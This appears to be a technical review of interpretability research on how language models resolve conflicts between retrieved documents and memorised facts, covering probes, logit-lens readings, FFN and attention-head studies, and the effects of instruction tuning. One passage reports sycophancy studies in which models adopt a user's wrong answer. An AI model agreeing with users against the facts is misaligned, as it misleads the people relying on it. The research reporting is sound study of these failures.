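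*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a mechanism that could make a memory head's contribution vary with the subject, even though the head's weights don't change. Some directions in a model's hidden states indicate whether the model recognises an entity. Heads that extract stored attributes attend more to recognised entities, and adding the "unknown entity" direction reduced this attention even for entities the model knew. This mechanism doesn't explain the effect of wording, since Poland is equally familiar in every version of the question.

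### Whether the losing answer survives

The third account predicts that the losing answer can still be decoded at the last layer, whichever answer wins. This distinguishes it from a version of the overwriting account in which late FFNs cancel the document's answer, but not from one in which they only promote a rival answer. In the invented example with Lyon and Paris, Lyon lost but still had a score of 3.5, down from a peak of 4.0.

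The output probabilities give some evidence that the memorised answer survives. In Gemma, it still had a probability of 0.03 after a persuasive passage against it, far more than an arbitrary token would get. A fairer comparison would be with a capital city that neither the passage nor memory supports.

The evidence from probes is mixed. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built prompts in which a model could get a name from only one source, either the text or its memory. They trained classifiers on the hidden state at the first generated token to tell which source the model had used. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a classifier that used only the final layer scored about 0.84 in all three models, and one that used all the layers scored 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the final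 layer contains a good deal of information about the source.

The combined classifier gave the most weight to layers 16, 19 and 21 of models with 28 to 32 layers, and almost none to layers after 24. The source is therefore probably easier to detect before the last layers than in them. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar decline in two 7-billion-parameter models that process images and text, where probes detected conflicts best in layers 15 to 22.

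Neither result refutes the prediction, because both kinds of probe test for the source or the presence of a conflict, not for the losing answer. Information about the winning answer can also become harder to read near the last layer, as in Ju and colleagues' password experiment.

Brink and colleagues also tested questions for which the model had memorised the answer and the document contained it too. Their classifier attributed 87.1% of the model's answers to the document. If the classifier is right, both sources can persist while the document contributes far more to the answer, so this account comes close to the displacement account for the most common use of RAG.

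Paraselli and colleagues found that early attention to a document largely suppresses recall at the subject's name in the question. This is the most serious challenge to the view that both sources persist, because if little memorised content forms there, late heads have little to weigh against the document.

The word order of the false statement may explain how the model can still recall the memorised fact. In "The capital of France is Rome", "France" comes before "Rome", so the model can't attend to the false capital when it processes "France". The FFNs at this position can retrieve Paris without interference from "Rome", even if recall fails at the second "France", in the question. Late heads could then copy Paris from that position in the document, as Jin and colleagues observed in GPT-2 XL. If so, rewriting the statement as "Rome is the capital of France" should make memorised answers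 less common, because both mentions of France would come after the false capital.

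## Does a late hidden state that resembles the no-document state mean that memory has won?

Much of the evidence for a late return to memory is that the hidden state with a document ends up close to the state without one, or that the document's answer loses its lead in the last layers. Researchers who conclude from this that memorised facts have taken over are assuming that the model has lost some of the document's information, and that whatever replaced it came from memory. Either assumption could be wrong even if every measurement is right.

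### When both runs are about to produce the same word

Yeh and Li measured the state that determines the next token, which creates a problem for their interpretation. If the model is about to write "Jimi" in both runs, both final states must produce a high score for "Jimi", so the two states should be similar whether the name came from the document or from memory.

No published study of RAG seems to have raised this objection, but work on next-token prediction supports its premise. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that training pulls each final hidden state towards the vector of the token that comes next and pushes it away from the vectors of other tokens. *Future Lens* (2023) reports that the next token is easiest to decode at the last layer, while the tokens after it are easiest to decode from the middle layers. So when a model is about to write "Jimi", information about "Hendrix" may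 fade from the final state simply because it isn't needed to predict the next token.

The table applies this to the Monterey question, using invented replies. The model has memorised the answer to the easy version, and it would have named Pete Townshend on the hard version.

| Query | Reply without the document | Reply with the document | Do the first words differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, short reply | Jimi Hendrix | Jimi Hendrix | No |
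| Easy, full sentence | The guitarist was Jimi Hendrix | The guitarist was Jimi Hendrix | No |
| Hard, short reply | Pete Townshend | Jimi Hendrix | Yes |
| Hard, full sentence | The guitarist was Pete Townshend | The guitarist was Jimi Hendrix | No |

The final states have to predict different first words only if the replies are short and the document changes the answer. Yeh and Li's appendix gives the prompts for judging answers and documents, but not the prompt the three models answered, so it isn't clear how the replies began.

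A small shift in the final state doesn't show that the model made little use of the document. Relevant documents also move the final state only slightly on hard queries, where the model had no correct answer of its own, and Yeh and Li take this as a sign that the documents often fail to influence the model. But Gemma answered 65.2% of its hard TriviaQA questions correctly when it had a relevant document, and by definition none of them without one, so the document changed most of these answers even though the final states stayed close. Perhaps the replies opened with the same word, or perhaps the difference between two names takes up only a small part of the state.

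The objection also explains why random documents leave the final state so far from the no-document state. Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of its easy TriviaQA questions when given a random document, and a refusal normally starts with a different word from an answer.

The StrategyQA results don't entirely fit the objection. All the questions are yes/no, so the two runs should often share a first token and, if the objection is right, their states should converge strongly. Qwen's states did, but Llama4's probe distance barely fell. Either Llama4 opened its replies with something other than "yes" or "no", or the convergence depends on more than the next token. Researchers could easily check this by sorting the questions by whether both runs produce the same first token. If the states converge only when the tokens match, the convergence is no evidence about memory.

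The closest published parallel comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions, either plain or with a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the suggested answer was always wrong. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate for any model was 46.6%. They then used the logit lens to compare the predictions at every layer with and without the opinion. In the Qwen models, the two sets of predictions converged again in the final layers, even though the opinion had often changed the answer.

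They explain that the relative probabilities of the options already favoured the user's answer by then. A small difference between two distributions can change which option is most likely. Suppose a model gives A 50% and B 40% on the plain question, and A 40% and B 50% after the user backs B. The answer changes from A to B, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that Wang and colleagues used, is only about 0.02, where zero means that the distributions are identical.

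### What a shrinking probe distance can hide

At the final layer, Yeh and Li's probe still separated the runs with and without a relevant document almost perfectly, so the state retains some trace of the document. That trace may not include the document's answer, because a probe could reach perfect accuracy just by detecting that the prompt contained a long passage, even if the state held nothing about Jimi Hendrix.

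The evidence that the trace has shrunk is the fall in the average distance from the probe's boundary. Yeh and Li scaled every state to length one, so this distance measures the trace relative to the rest of the state. If the rest of the state grows, the distance falls even if the document's contribution stays the same.

Suppose that at a middle layer the states with and without a document lie 2 units either side of the boundary, and that each state also has a part of length 3 that depends on the question. After scaling, the distance is:

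`2 / √(2² + 3²) = 0.55`

By the final layer, the document's part is still 2, but the part that depends on the question has doubled:

`2 / √(2² + 6²) = 0.32`

These invented numbers almost reproduce Gemma's distances on TriviaQA, 0.54 and 0.31, without any loss of document information. There is also some reason to expect the question's part to grow, because the final state has to favour one token out of the whole vocabulary, and that token differs from question to question.

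The relative size of a contribution matters because the model rescales the final state before it computes the logits. A contribution that makes up a smaller share of the state has less effect on the output, which gives the late-layer claim some support. But the probe's direction separates prompts with a document from prompts without one, and it may not be the direction that separates "Jimi" from "Pete". The state's component along the first direction could shrink while its component along the second grows.

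PCA is a further complication because the directions it keeps can change between layers. If the final states differ mainly in which answer they make most likely, PCA may use most of its 16 directions for those differences and drop part of the difference that the document makes. This is even more likely in the two-dimensional plots.

### Answers that lose to something other than memory

The logit lens avoids some of these problems by tracking particular answers, but it doesn't show where the winning answer came from. For example, the wrong answer "5" that Ma and colleagues report may have come from the question. They acknowledge that some of the rank changes they counted may be legitimate reasoning steps.

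Late layers can also overturn correct answers in tasks where no memorised fact competes with them, so we can't conclude from a reversal alone that memory caused it.

#### Character counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Datta, Marreddy and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters, using prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. The probes worked whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

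Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two models. They measured how much each late component widened the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-to-last FFN | 4 | negligible |
| Last attention block | 9 | 0.2 |
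| Last FFN | 8 | 7.5 |

Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", whatever the word. It is unlikely to have memorised a wrong letter count for every word, so its late layers seem to be promoting a default answer. A default also comes from training, so one could still say that the weights override what the model worked out from the prompt, but that is a much weaker claim than that the late layers restore a memorised fact.

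Choosing examples that the model answers wrongly exaggerates the suppression. In these examples, the model's answer must end up more probable than the correct one. Early readings usually give both answers little probability, so the gap between them must open later. Ma and colleagues' flip count has a related limitation, because if the correct answer ranks first at some point in a run that ends in an error, it must lose that rank later.

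#### Few-shot classification

Late layers can also move towards the prompt and away from memorised knowledge. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight labelled examples before the item to be classified, in a format such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". When all eight examples had the label "cat", six models labelled at most 12% of the dogs correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly every dog at layers 9 to 11, but for none of them by layer 14. The label from the prompt had overridden the model's memorised knowledge of dogs, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the late-layer claim.

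However, the score also fell from nearly 100% to 49% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels, so misleading labels can't explain the whole drop. The high score in the middle layers may also be misleading, because it covers only descriptions of dogs. A logit lens that favoured "dog" at those layers for any prompt would also score 100%. Liu points out that such a bias would affect both conditions equally. The comparison between them would then still be valid, but the high score wouldn't show that the middle layers contain the right answer. Taking the same readings for descriptions of cats would be a simple control.

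Liu's patching results don't depend on the logit lens. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention activations in three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's 0.443. Patching the FFNs in two of these layers recovered at most 6% of the difference. At least in this model, attention did most of the overriding.

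#### Sycophancy

Wang and colleagues also found a late shift towards the prompt. On plain questions, Llama3.1-8B began to favour the correct option in the middle-to-late layers. When the user had stated a wrong opinion, it shifted towards the user's option instead, with a turning point at about layer 19 of 32.

In this case the correct option never gained a strong lead, so the late layers had little to overwrite. The opinion seems to have stopped the preference for the correct option from forming, much as a conflicting document can suppress recall at the subject's name. Researchers could not have distinguished this from a case where the correct option gained a strong lead and then lost it by looking only at the final answer.

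### FFN activity is a poor measure of memory

The overwriting account also treats activity in late FFNs as a sign that the model is using memorised facts. Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, tested what FFNs do by scaling the output of one at a time while a model searched for an answer in a prompt of about 8,000 tokens:

`h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + α u_l`

Setting `α` to 0 removes the FFN's output, and setting `α` to 2 doubles that output. Yang measured the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeded the highest logit of any other token. This margin also falls when an FFN only raises a rival token's logit.

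A layer counts as a suppressor if removing its FFN output raises the margin and doubling that output lowers it, and as an amplifier if the effects are reversed. In many layers both changes lowered the margin, which suggests that training had set the FFN's strength about right for the task.

Yang used literal tasks, in which the question shared words with the relevant passage, and semantic tasks, in which it shared very few. Across four models, 60 of 100 layers changed role between the two, counting moves to and from a category for weak or mixed effects. On a stricter test that required clear effects in opposite directions, 20 layers switched. For example, weakening the FFN in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B hurt literal retrieval but helped semantic retrieval. Yang points out that a fixed store of facts shouldn't help one kind of retrieval and hurt the other.

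The last FFN was a suppressor in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that late FFNs often suppress an answer in the prompt, which supports part of the overwriting account. But Yang suggests that the last FFN adds general tendencies, such as a preference for common continuations, rather than a memorised answer to the question.

Part of the effect might come from the length of the FFN's output rather than its content. Like the output of entropy neurons, it may shrink the differences between logits by making the state longer. Removing the FFN's output would then increase a leading answer's margin and doubling it would reduce that margin, as with a suppressor. Yang shows that the length of FFN outputs doesn't predict the FFNs' roles across layers, but this doesn't rule out a length effect in the last layer.

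The result also depends on the task. When Yang used natural questions about long documents, the last FFN of Qwen2.5-7B was again a suppressor on average. In Qwen3.5-9B, the margin improved whether Yang removed the last FFN's output or doubled it.

FFNs can be strongly active even when a model uses a document correctly. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters writing long reports. They measured the length of each FFN's output, `‖u_l‖`, when the model produced the number of the source it was citing. In both models, the outputs they selected as most informative were longer for correct citations than for wrong ones. They interpret this as the model confirming the document's claim from memory.

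This seems to contradict ReDeEP, where Sun, Zang and colleagues linked late FFN activity to hallucination. Dassen and colleagues consider ReDeEP's score, which relies on the logit lens, an unreliable proxy for what happens in the residual stream. But the length of a vector doesn't show what it contains either. A model also can't have memorised which number a document has in a particular prompt, so a long FFN output at the citation number need not involve recall.

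Dassen and colleagues also compared the directions of the attention and FFN outputs. In the smaller model, these agreed more closely when the citation was correct. Closer agreement went with wrong citations in the larger model, and they suggest this is because attention and the FFN have separate roles there. However, only one of their three classifiers used the measure that showed this link with wrong citations, and the other two showed the opposite. So neither the amount of FFN activity nor its agreement with attention reliably shows which source the model is using.

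### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would use conflicts in which the two answers start with different tokens, such as "Lyon" and "Paris", and make the model begin its reply with the answer. Tighidet and colleagues' method is a useful starting point because they build each false statement to contradict the model's own answer from memory.

The test should report easy and hard queries separately, to show whether the late layers favour memory even when it is wrong. For hard queries, an accurate document is enough to create a conflict if the model's memorised answer is wrong. The documents should also vary in length and wording. Most of the models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a plain false statement almost every time, so using only such statements would leave few cases where memory wins.

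The researchers would then patch late activations between the runs with and without the document. Patching the whole hidden state would not be informative, because a late state already contains the model's choice. For example, *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) replaced the last position's state with one from a standard wording of the same question, and used a state from a different question as a control. The difference in how often the two patches recovered the right answer was 0.02 about halfway through the network and 0.80 in the last quarter. The paper presents this as evidence that late layers hold more knowledge about the item, but the patch could simply have carried over the answer.

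*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it patches between two prompts that the same model answers differently, a standard prompt and one that adds information about time. In all four models, moving a single token's state from the run with added time information into the standard run hardly ever changed the answer in the first 60% of the network, but often did later. This shows where a state becomes sufficient to change the answer, but not which components made it so.

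For RAG, researchers should therefore patch the outputs of late FFNs and attention heads separately, from the no-document run into the run with the document. If the late layers favour the memorised answer whatever the document contains, the patched outputs should resemble the ones they replace, and the answer should rarely change. If the document has displaced memory, the patched outputs should restore the memorised answer.

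In the invented four-layer model, Lyon leads Paris by 4.0 to 2.5 after layer 3. Suppose that without the document, layer 4 adds nothing to Lyon and 2.5 to Paris. Patching this output into the run with the document gives "Paris" by 5.0 to 4.0. In the original table, the run with the document already ends in "Paris" because of layer 4, so the patch doesn't change the answer. But if layer 4 had added only 0.5 to each city in that run, the patch would change the answer from "Lyon" to "Paris".

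This test needs two controls, because a patch that merely damages the model could also make the document's answer less likely, and that could be mistaken for a return to memory. One control is to insert late outputs from a no-document run on an unrelated question, which should not favour Paris. The other is to count answers that match neither the document nor the memorised fact. When Paraselli and colleagues inserted late states at the first layer, such answers stayed close to zero for states from most layers, but became more common with states from the last layer in Qwen and Gemma and from around layer 30 onwards in Ministral. They suspect that very late states either no longer relate to the entity or are unlike anything the model normally processes at the first layer.

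## Is the pattern present before instruction tuning?

The measurements behind the late-layer claim come mainly from instruction-tuned models, but Yeh and Li also found the late return in base models. It therefore doesn't seem to be just a side effect of tuning that developers might be able to remove by tuning their models differently. The large shift that random documents cause in the final hidden state is a separate result, and it appears mostly after tuning.

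### What changes between the base and tuned versions

The evidence for the return in base models consists of PCA plots for Gemma3-27B and Llama4-17B. It is weaker than the evidence for tuned models because Yeh and Li report no probe distances for base models. The plots can show that the states converge, but not whether tuning strengthens or weakens the convergence. Tuned Llama4 had the smallest falls in probe distance, and a similar fall in the base version could be hard to see in a plot. Qwen3-Next-80B had the largest falls, but Alibaba did not release a base version of it.

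Random documents cause a shift in tuned models that is largely absent in base models, and the two kinds of model differ just as sharply in their answers. The table shows their answers to easy TriviaQA questions with a random document in the prompt.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, base | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemma, tuned | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
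| Llama4, base | 91.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama4, tuned | 38.7% | 2.5% | 58.8% |

Base Gemma nearly always answers from memory even when given an irrelevant document. Tuned Gemma declines to answer almost all of the same questions, although it can answer them when the prompt contains no document. Tuning seems to amplify a tendency the base model already has. Yeh and Li report that base models decline less than 20% of the time, but with random documents, base Gemma declined 21.3% of easy NQ questions and 35.8% of hard ones.

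Declining is useful when a model hasn't memorised the answer. On hard TriviaQA questions with a random document, base Gemma gave a wrong answer 65.4% of the time and tuned Gemma 1.9%. But tuned Gemma also stops using facts it has memorised. With a distracting document, it answered 8.5% of easy questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for base Gemma. The prompt may explain some of this. If the prompt instructed them to answer from the document, the tuned models may have followed that instruction better.

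The plots show that random documents shift the final state only slightly in base models, which rarely refuse. This fits the explanation that the shift occurs because refusals start with a different word. But refusals probably don't explain the whole shift. With random documents, tuned Llama4 declined to answer roughly 63% of all TriviaQA questions and 99% of all PopQA questions, yet the final-layer probe distance between prompts with and without a random document was almost the same on both datasets, at 0.71 and 0.75.

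The base models also lack a useful control. In the tuned models, the shift seen with random documents was evidence against a general tendency of all prompts to end up alike. In the base models, the final states lie close together whatever the document. The plots therefore don't show whether the late return there reflects this general tendency or memory, which is the model's only source for the answer when the document is random.

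### Is the transformer decoder responsible?

Yeh and Li suggest that the return is more like a property of the transformer decoder, which predicts each token from the ones before it, than an artifact of tuning. Finding the return in base models is evidence against tuning as the cause. But a base model has already been pretrained, so the cause could also be the text it learned from or the objective of predicting the next token.

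The training text and the training objective are both plausible causes. Much of the text repeats facts that appear elsewhere in it, so if a model has already memorised who burned his guitar at Monterey, late layers that rely on memory will usually help it predict the next passage on the subject. The objective rewards a final state that gives the right next token a high probability, whichever source that token came from. Neither explanation depends on anything specific to the decoder.

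To separate these causes, researchers could train small models from scratch and change one factor at a time:

- **Text:** Train the same network on documents that mostly repeat facts from the rest of the corpus, and then on documents that mostly replace them.
- **Objective:** Keep the text, but train the network to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one.
- **Architecture:** Keep the text and the next-token objective, but use a recurrent network.

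If the return remains when the architecture changes but disappears when the text changes, the decoder isn't the cause. A check that takes less compute would be to measure the hidden states of a network with random weights, then those of checkpoints saved during pretraining. An effect of the architecture alone should appear with little training.

Results on base models show that the architecture doesn't determine how a model weighs the prompt against memorised facts. Fouilhé and colleagues gave base models one-sentence false statements about six kinds of fact. GPT-2 XL gave the prompt's answer 93% of the time, Pythia-12B 81%, Ministral-3-14B 73%, and Qwen3-14B 40%. All four are transformer decoders. Among the Qwen3 base models, the figure ranged from 89% for the smallest to 39% for the 8B model.

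Part of this variation reflects how much each model knows. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest Qwen3 base model recalled 28% of the facts and the largest 64%, so the smallest often had no memorised answer to give. These results also measure only the models' answers, so all of these models could still share a late return in their hidden states.

### The same attention heads before and after tuning

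More detailed evidence comes from the attention heads that favour the prompt's answer (context heads) or the memorised one (memory heads). In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared these heads in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked whether tuning makes a new set of heads important, which they call rewiring, or changes how strongly the existing ones act, which they call gating.

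A typical prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". They used 764 such facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, all with answers of a single token, and measured each model's preference as:

`L = logit(prompt's answer) − logit(memorised answer)`

A head scored highly if a small change in its output would change `L` a lot. The researchers then compared the ten highest-scoring heads in the base model, `A`, with the ten in its tuned version, `B`:

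`J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|`

This Jaccard overlap is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap across context heads and memory heads was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, whereas random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. So the same heads mostly remain important. The result is least secure for Qwen, because its overlap is right at the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance for high overlap.

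The connections between components changed more than the heads did. The overlap in the 50 most important connections was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Pandere and colleagues describe the connections as preserved in Llama and reach no conclusion about the other two models.

Tuning also left the heads at about the same depth. Across the models, 81% to 100% of the important heads shared by the base and tuned versions were in the upper half of the network. The median layer moved from 24 to 22 in Llama, which has 28 layers, and from 32 to 31 in Qwen, which has 36. In Gemma, it stayed at layer 28 of 34.

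These medians lie about 80% to 90% of the way through the network, within the range where tuned Llama4's hidden states move back towards the no-document states. So the heads that select between document and memory are already in the late layers before tuning, which fits Yeh and Li's view that the pattern does not come from tuning. But because these late heads include both context heads and memory heads, the result fits the account in which heads determine which source the model uses better than it fits a built-in return to memory.

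#### Testing the heads by ablation

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Pandere and colleagues amplified or suppressed the five strongest context heads or memory heads in all six models. They predicted in advance whether each of 36 interventions would make the model give the prompt's answer more or less often, and every prediction was right. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about 2⁻³⁶, which is too small because it treats the interventions as independent even though several act on the same heads. They had also selected the heads for their influence on whether the model gives the prompt's answer or the memorised one.

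Their control is more convincing. Suppressing five random heads from the upper half changed the share of prompt answers by no more than 3 percentage points on average. The table shows the effect of replacing the outputs of the five strongest context heads with average values.

| Model | Prompt's answer, base | Drop after ablation, base | Prompt's answer, tuned | Drop after ablation, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
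| Llama | 67.5% | 31 points | 26.3% | 10 points |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 41 points | 22.0% | 12 points |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 83 points | 36.9% | 34 points |

The drops are smaller in the tuned models, but those models gave the prompt's answer less often to begin with. The ablation removed about 95% of such answers in base Gemma and 92% in tuned Gemma, compared with 64% and 55% for Qwen and 46% and 38% for Llama. The context heads therefore matter nearly as much after tuning as before.

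It is less clear what tuning changed. Pandere and colleagues argue that it turned the same heads slightly towards memory, based on an index of each head's role:

`S = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|)`

Here `c` is how much the head promotes the prompt's answer and `m` is how much it promotes the memorised one. A pure context head scores 1 and a pure memory head scores −1. The average index barely changed in any of the three families, and in one it shifted slightly towards the prompt. Yet the share of prompt answers fell by 41 to 50 percentage points in all three.

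The index doesn't measure changes in a head's overall strength, because doubling both `c` and `m` leaves `S` the same. Tuning may also have changed the information that reaches these heads from earlier layers. So the study shows that the same heads matter, but not that changes in those heads caused the change in answers. Inserting the tuned model's head outputs into the base model, one group at a time, would test this causal claim directly.

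### Whether tuning favours memory depends on the model and the prompt

Prompt answers fell after tuning, although one would expect tuning to make a model follow the user. The statements were false, so rejecting them was usually correct. The tuned models were much easier to persuade with a passage that elaborated on the falsehood. Llama gave the prompt's answer 98.3% of the time before tuning and 95.4% after, Qwen 100% and 87.8%, and Gemma 99.7% and 99.2%.

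Tuning may make models sceptical of terse, unsupported claims, as Pandere and colleagues conclude, but their terse prompts and their passages also differ in form. The terse prompts repeat the words of the false statement and stop before the answer, while the passages end with an explicit question and the start of an answer. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, switching between such forms could reverse a model's choice even when the false statement stayed the same. Testing a terse statement followed by the same explicit question would show how much of the difference comes from the passage.

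Fouilhé and colleagues also found no consistent effect of tuning. The table shows how many percentage points the share of memorised answers changed from the base version to the tuned one. Mistral released two tuned versions of Ministral-3, one for following instructions and one for reasoning.

| Facts | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
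| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Average of all six kinds | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Only Ministral-3 Instruct moved towards memory overall, as Pandere and colleagues' models did. Unlike those models, it also resisted the longer passages, giving the prompt's answer 71% to 76% of the time, depending on its size, compared with 97% for the base versions.

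The averages combine very different results for different model sizes. On questions about who wrote a book, tuning lowered the share of memorised answers by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 7.2 points in the 14-billion one. Tuning can also reduce memorised answers without making a model follow the prompt more. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the share of prompt answers fell too, from 89% to 76%, so more of its answers matched neither source. The test's ten-token limit on answers may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

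#### Models that appear in more than one study

A third study helps to explain the disagreement because it shares models with both of the others. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, analysed 16 models using false statements in 19 styles, including rumours, appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". They asked each model two yes/no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false answer. A model counted as following the prompt only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They then calculated:

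`CFR = C / (C + M)`

`C` is the number of cases in which the model followed the prompt, and `M` is the number in which it followed memory. The formula leaves out inconsistent replies. The researchers also left out facts that a model got wrong without the false statement, so a low score can't mean the model didn't know the answer.

Most base models followed the prompt at least as often as their tuned versions. The difference was particularly large for Llama-3.2-3B, the only model that Du and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues both tested in base and tuned form. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed the prompt 18.1% more. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed the prompt more, with prompt answers rising from 39% in the base model to 71%.

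The studies agree on the direction when they test the same model, even though their prompts differ, so much of the apparent disagreement probably comes from comparing different models. The topics are a less likely explanation, because Pandere and colleagues used mostly sports facts, and tuning moved Qwen3 away from memory by 11.8 points on those facts.

The wording of the prompt probably matters too. For capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues normally asked an explicit question, whereas Pandere and colleagues used terse prompts that repeat the words of the false statement. Tuned Qwen3-14B gave far more memorised answers with the repeated wording, so different wording might have reversed the apparent effect of tuning on this model.

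#### Chat templates

Both groups gave tuned models plain text without a chat template. This keeps the comparison with base models fair, but it isn't how people normally use tuned models. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that the template matters when they tested whether eight models could find a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most tuned models did worse than their base versions with a template but recovered without one, and some then did better than their base versions.

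The losses were sometimes small. Llama-2-13B-Chat reproduced 92.1% of the sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The template also reduced attention to the user's text. When Wang, Bai and colleagues artificially increased that attention, the model recovered slightly, to 93.8%. No memorised answer competes with the hidden sentence in this test, so it can't show whether the model falls back on memory. But the results suggest that plain-text tests may overestimate how well tuned models use their prompts in practice.

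### Context use rises and falls during tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can miss changes that occur during tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B while tuning them on public instruction datasets. Their tests included altered biographies and invented events, such as an earthquake that moves Afghanistan's capital from Kabul to Herat. In other tests, they asked the model to finish a famous quotation with the wrong word.

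Llama2-7B followed the prompt in about 30% of these conflicts before tuning. The rate rose to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Comparing the model only before and after tuning would miss most of this change. Goyal and colleagues used the tuning dataset's template throughout, including before tuning, so part of the early rise may just reflect the model learning the format, but that wouldn't explain the later fall.

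They tested several possible causes of the fall. In a test about capitals, it still occurred after they removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals, so it wasn't simply caused by the model memorising the relevant facts. It also occurred when they kept only examples that came with a context. But it nearly disappeared when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context. This suggests that the fall comes from examples in which the context repeats something the model has already memorised.

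A one-layer model shows how such examples could cause the fall. It reads a context token `c`, a subject `s` and a relation `r`, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", and computes its logits as:

`z = σ_c v(c) + σ_s v(s) + σ_r v(r)`

The `σ` terms are attention weights, and each `v` is the list of scores that a token contributes to the possible answers. If the relation itself receives no attention, a training example pushes attention towards the context in proportion to:

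`σ_c σ_s (v(c) − v(s)) · (e_a − p)`

Here `p` is the model's list of probabilities and `e_a` is the ideal list, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. Training pushes the model towards whichever of the context and the subject supports the answer more. That is the context when the model doesn't know the fact, and the subject when it has memorised it. Unknown facts produce larger errors at first, so they dominate the training. As the model learns to read them from the context, those errors shrink and the memorised facts begin to dominate.

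Goyal and colleagues prove that, for some learning rate, this reversal occurs within two training steps when only the attention weights are trained. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but the filtering experiment is better evidence that something like it happens in real models.

The training method can also change the outcome. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) compares ordinary instruction tuning, on the same base models, with a version that puts relevant text before each response and trains the model only on the response. On questions where the text conflicted with memory, accuracy was higher with the added text than with ordinary tuning, at 75.1% versus 54.1% for Llama 2, 72.3% versus 60.7% for Llama 3.1, and 71.0% versus 58.2% for Qwen 2.5. Models that were also trained on the added text itself recalled more facts without a document but used documents less when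 they had them.

The tuned versions of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 may therefore differ because their developers used different data or stopped tuning at different points, but public descriptions of the finished models aren't enough to test this. None of these tuning experiments tracked how the late return changes. Goyal and colleagues found that attention to the context rose and then fell as they tuned Llama2-7B, but they averaged attention over all layers, so the late layers may have changed more than the rest or hardly at all.

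## What the pattern implies for questions the model cannot answer alone

Developers add retrieval mainly for hard questions, which are those a model fails to answer correctly without documents. Yeh and Li argue that the late return does the most harm on these questions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model needs outside evidence to answer a hard question, because its memory doesn't supply the answer.
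2. In the final layers, memory gains influence and the retrieved evidence loses it.
3. Retrieval therefore helps least on the questions that need it most.

The conclusion needs more than these two premises. The late push towards memory must be large enough to change the answer. In the invented example with Lyon and Paris, a smaller push would have left Lyon ahead. The model must also have a wrong answer in memory for the final layers to favour. Yeh and Li count a question as hard if the model answers it wrongly or declines to answer, and when it declines, there may be no memorised answer to return to.

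### Accuracy with one relevant document

The table gives the accuracy of the three tuned models on hard questions when the prompt contains one relevant document. The number of hard questions is in brackets.

| Dataset | Gemma | Llama4 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 65.2% (50) | 62.8% (42) | 64.5% (41) |
| NQ | 62.1% (83) | 64.0% (82) | 66.7% (79) |
| PopQA | 70.5% (134) | 79.8% (107) | 81.0% (48) |
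| StrategyQA | 44.3% (45) | 35.3% (60) | 44.0% (60) |

Without documents, accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so a single relevant document raises it from zero to between 62% and 81% on the three factual datasets. On easy questions, where accuracy starts at 100%, adding the document lowers it to between 73% and 95%.

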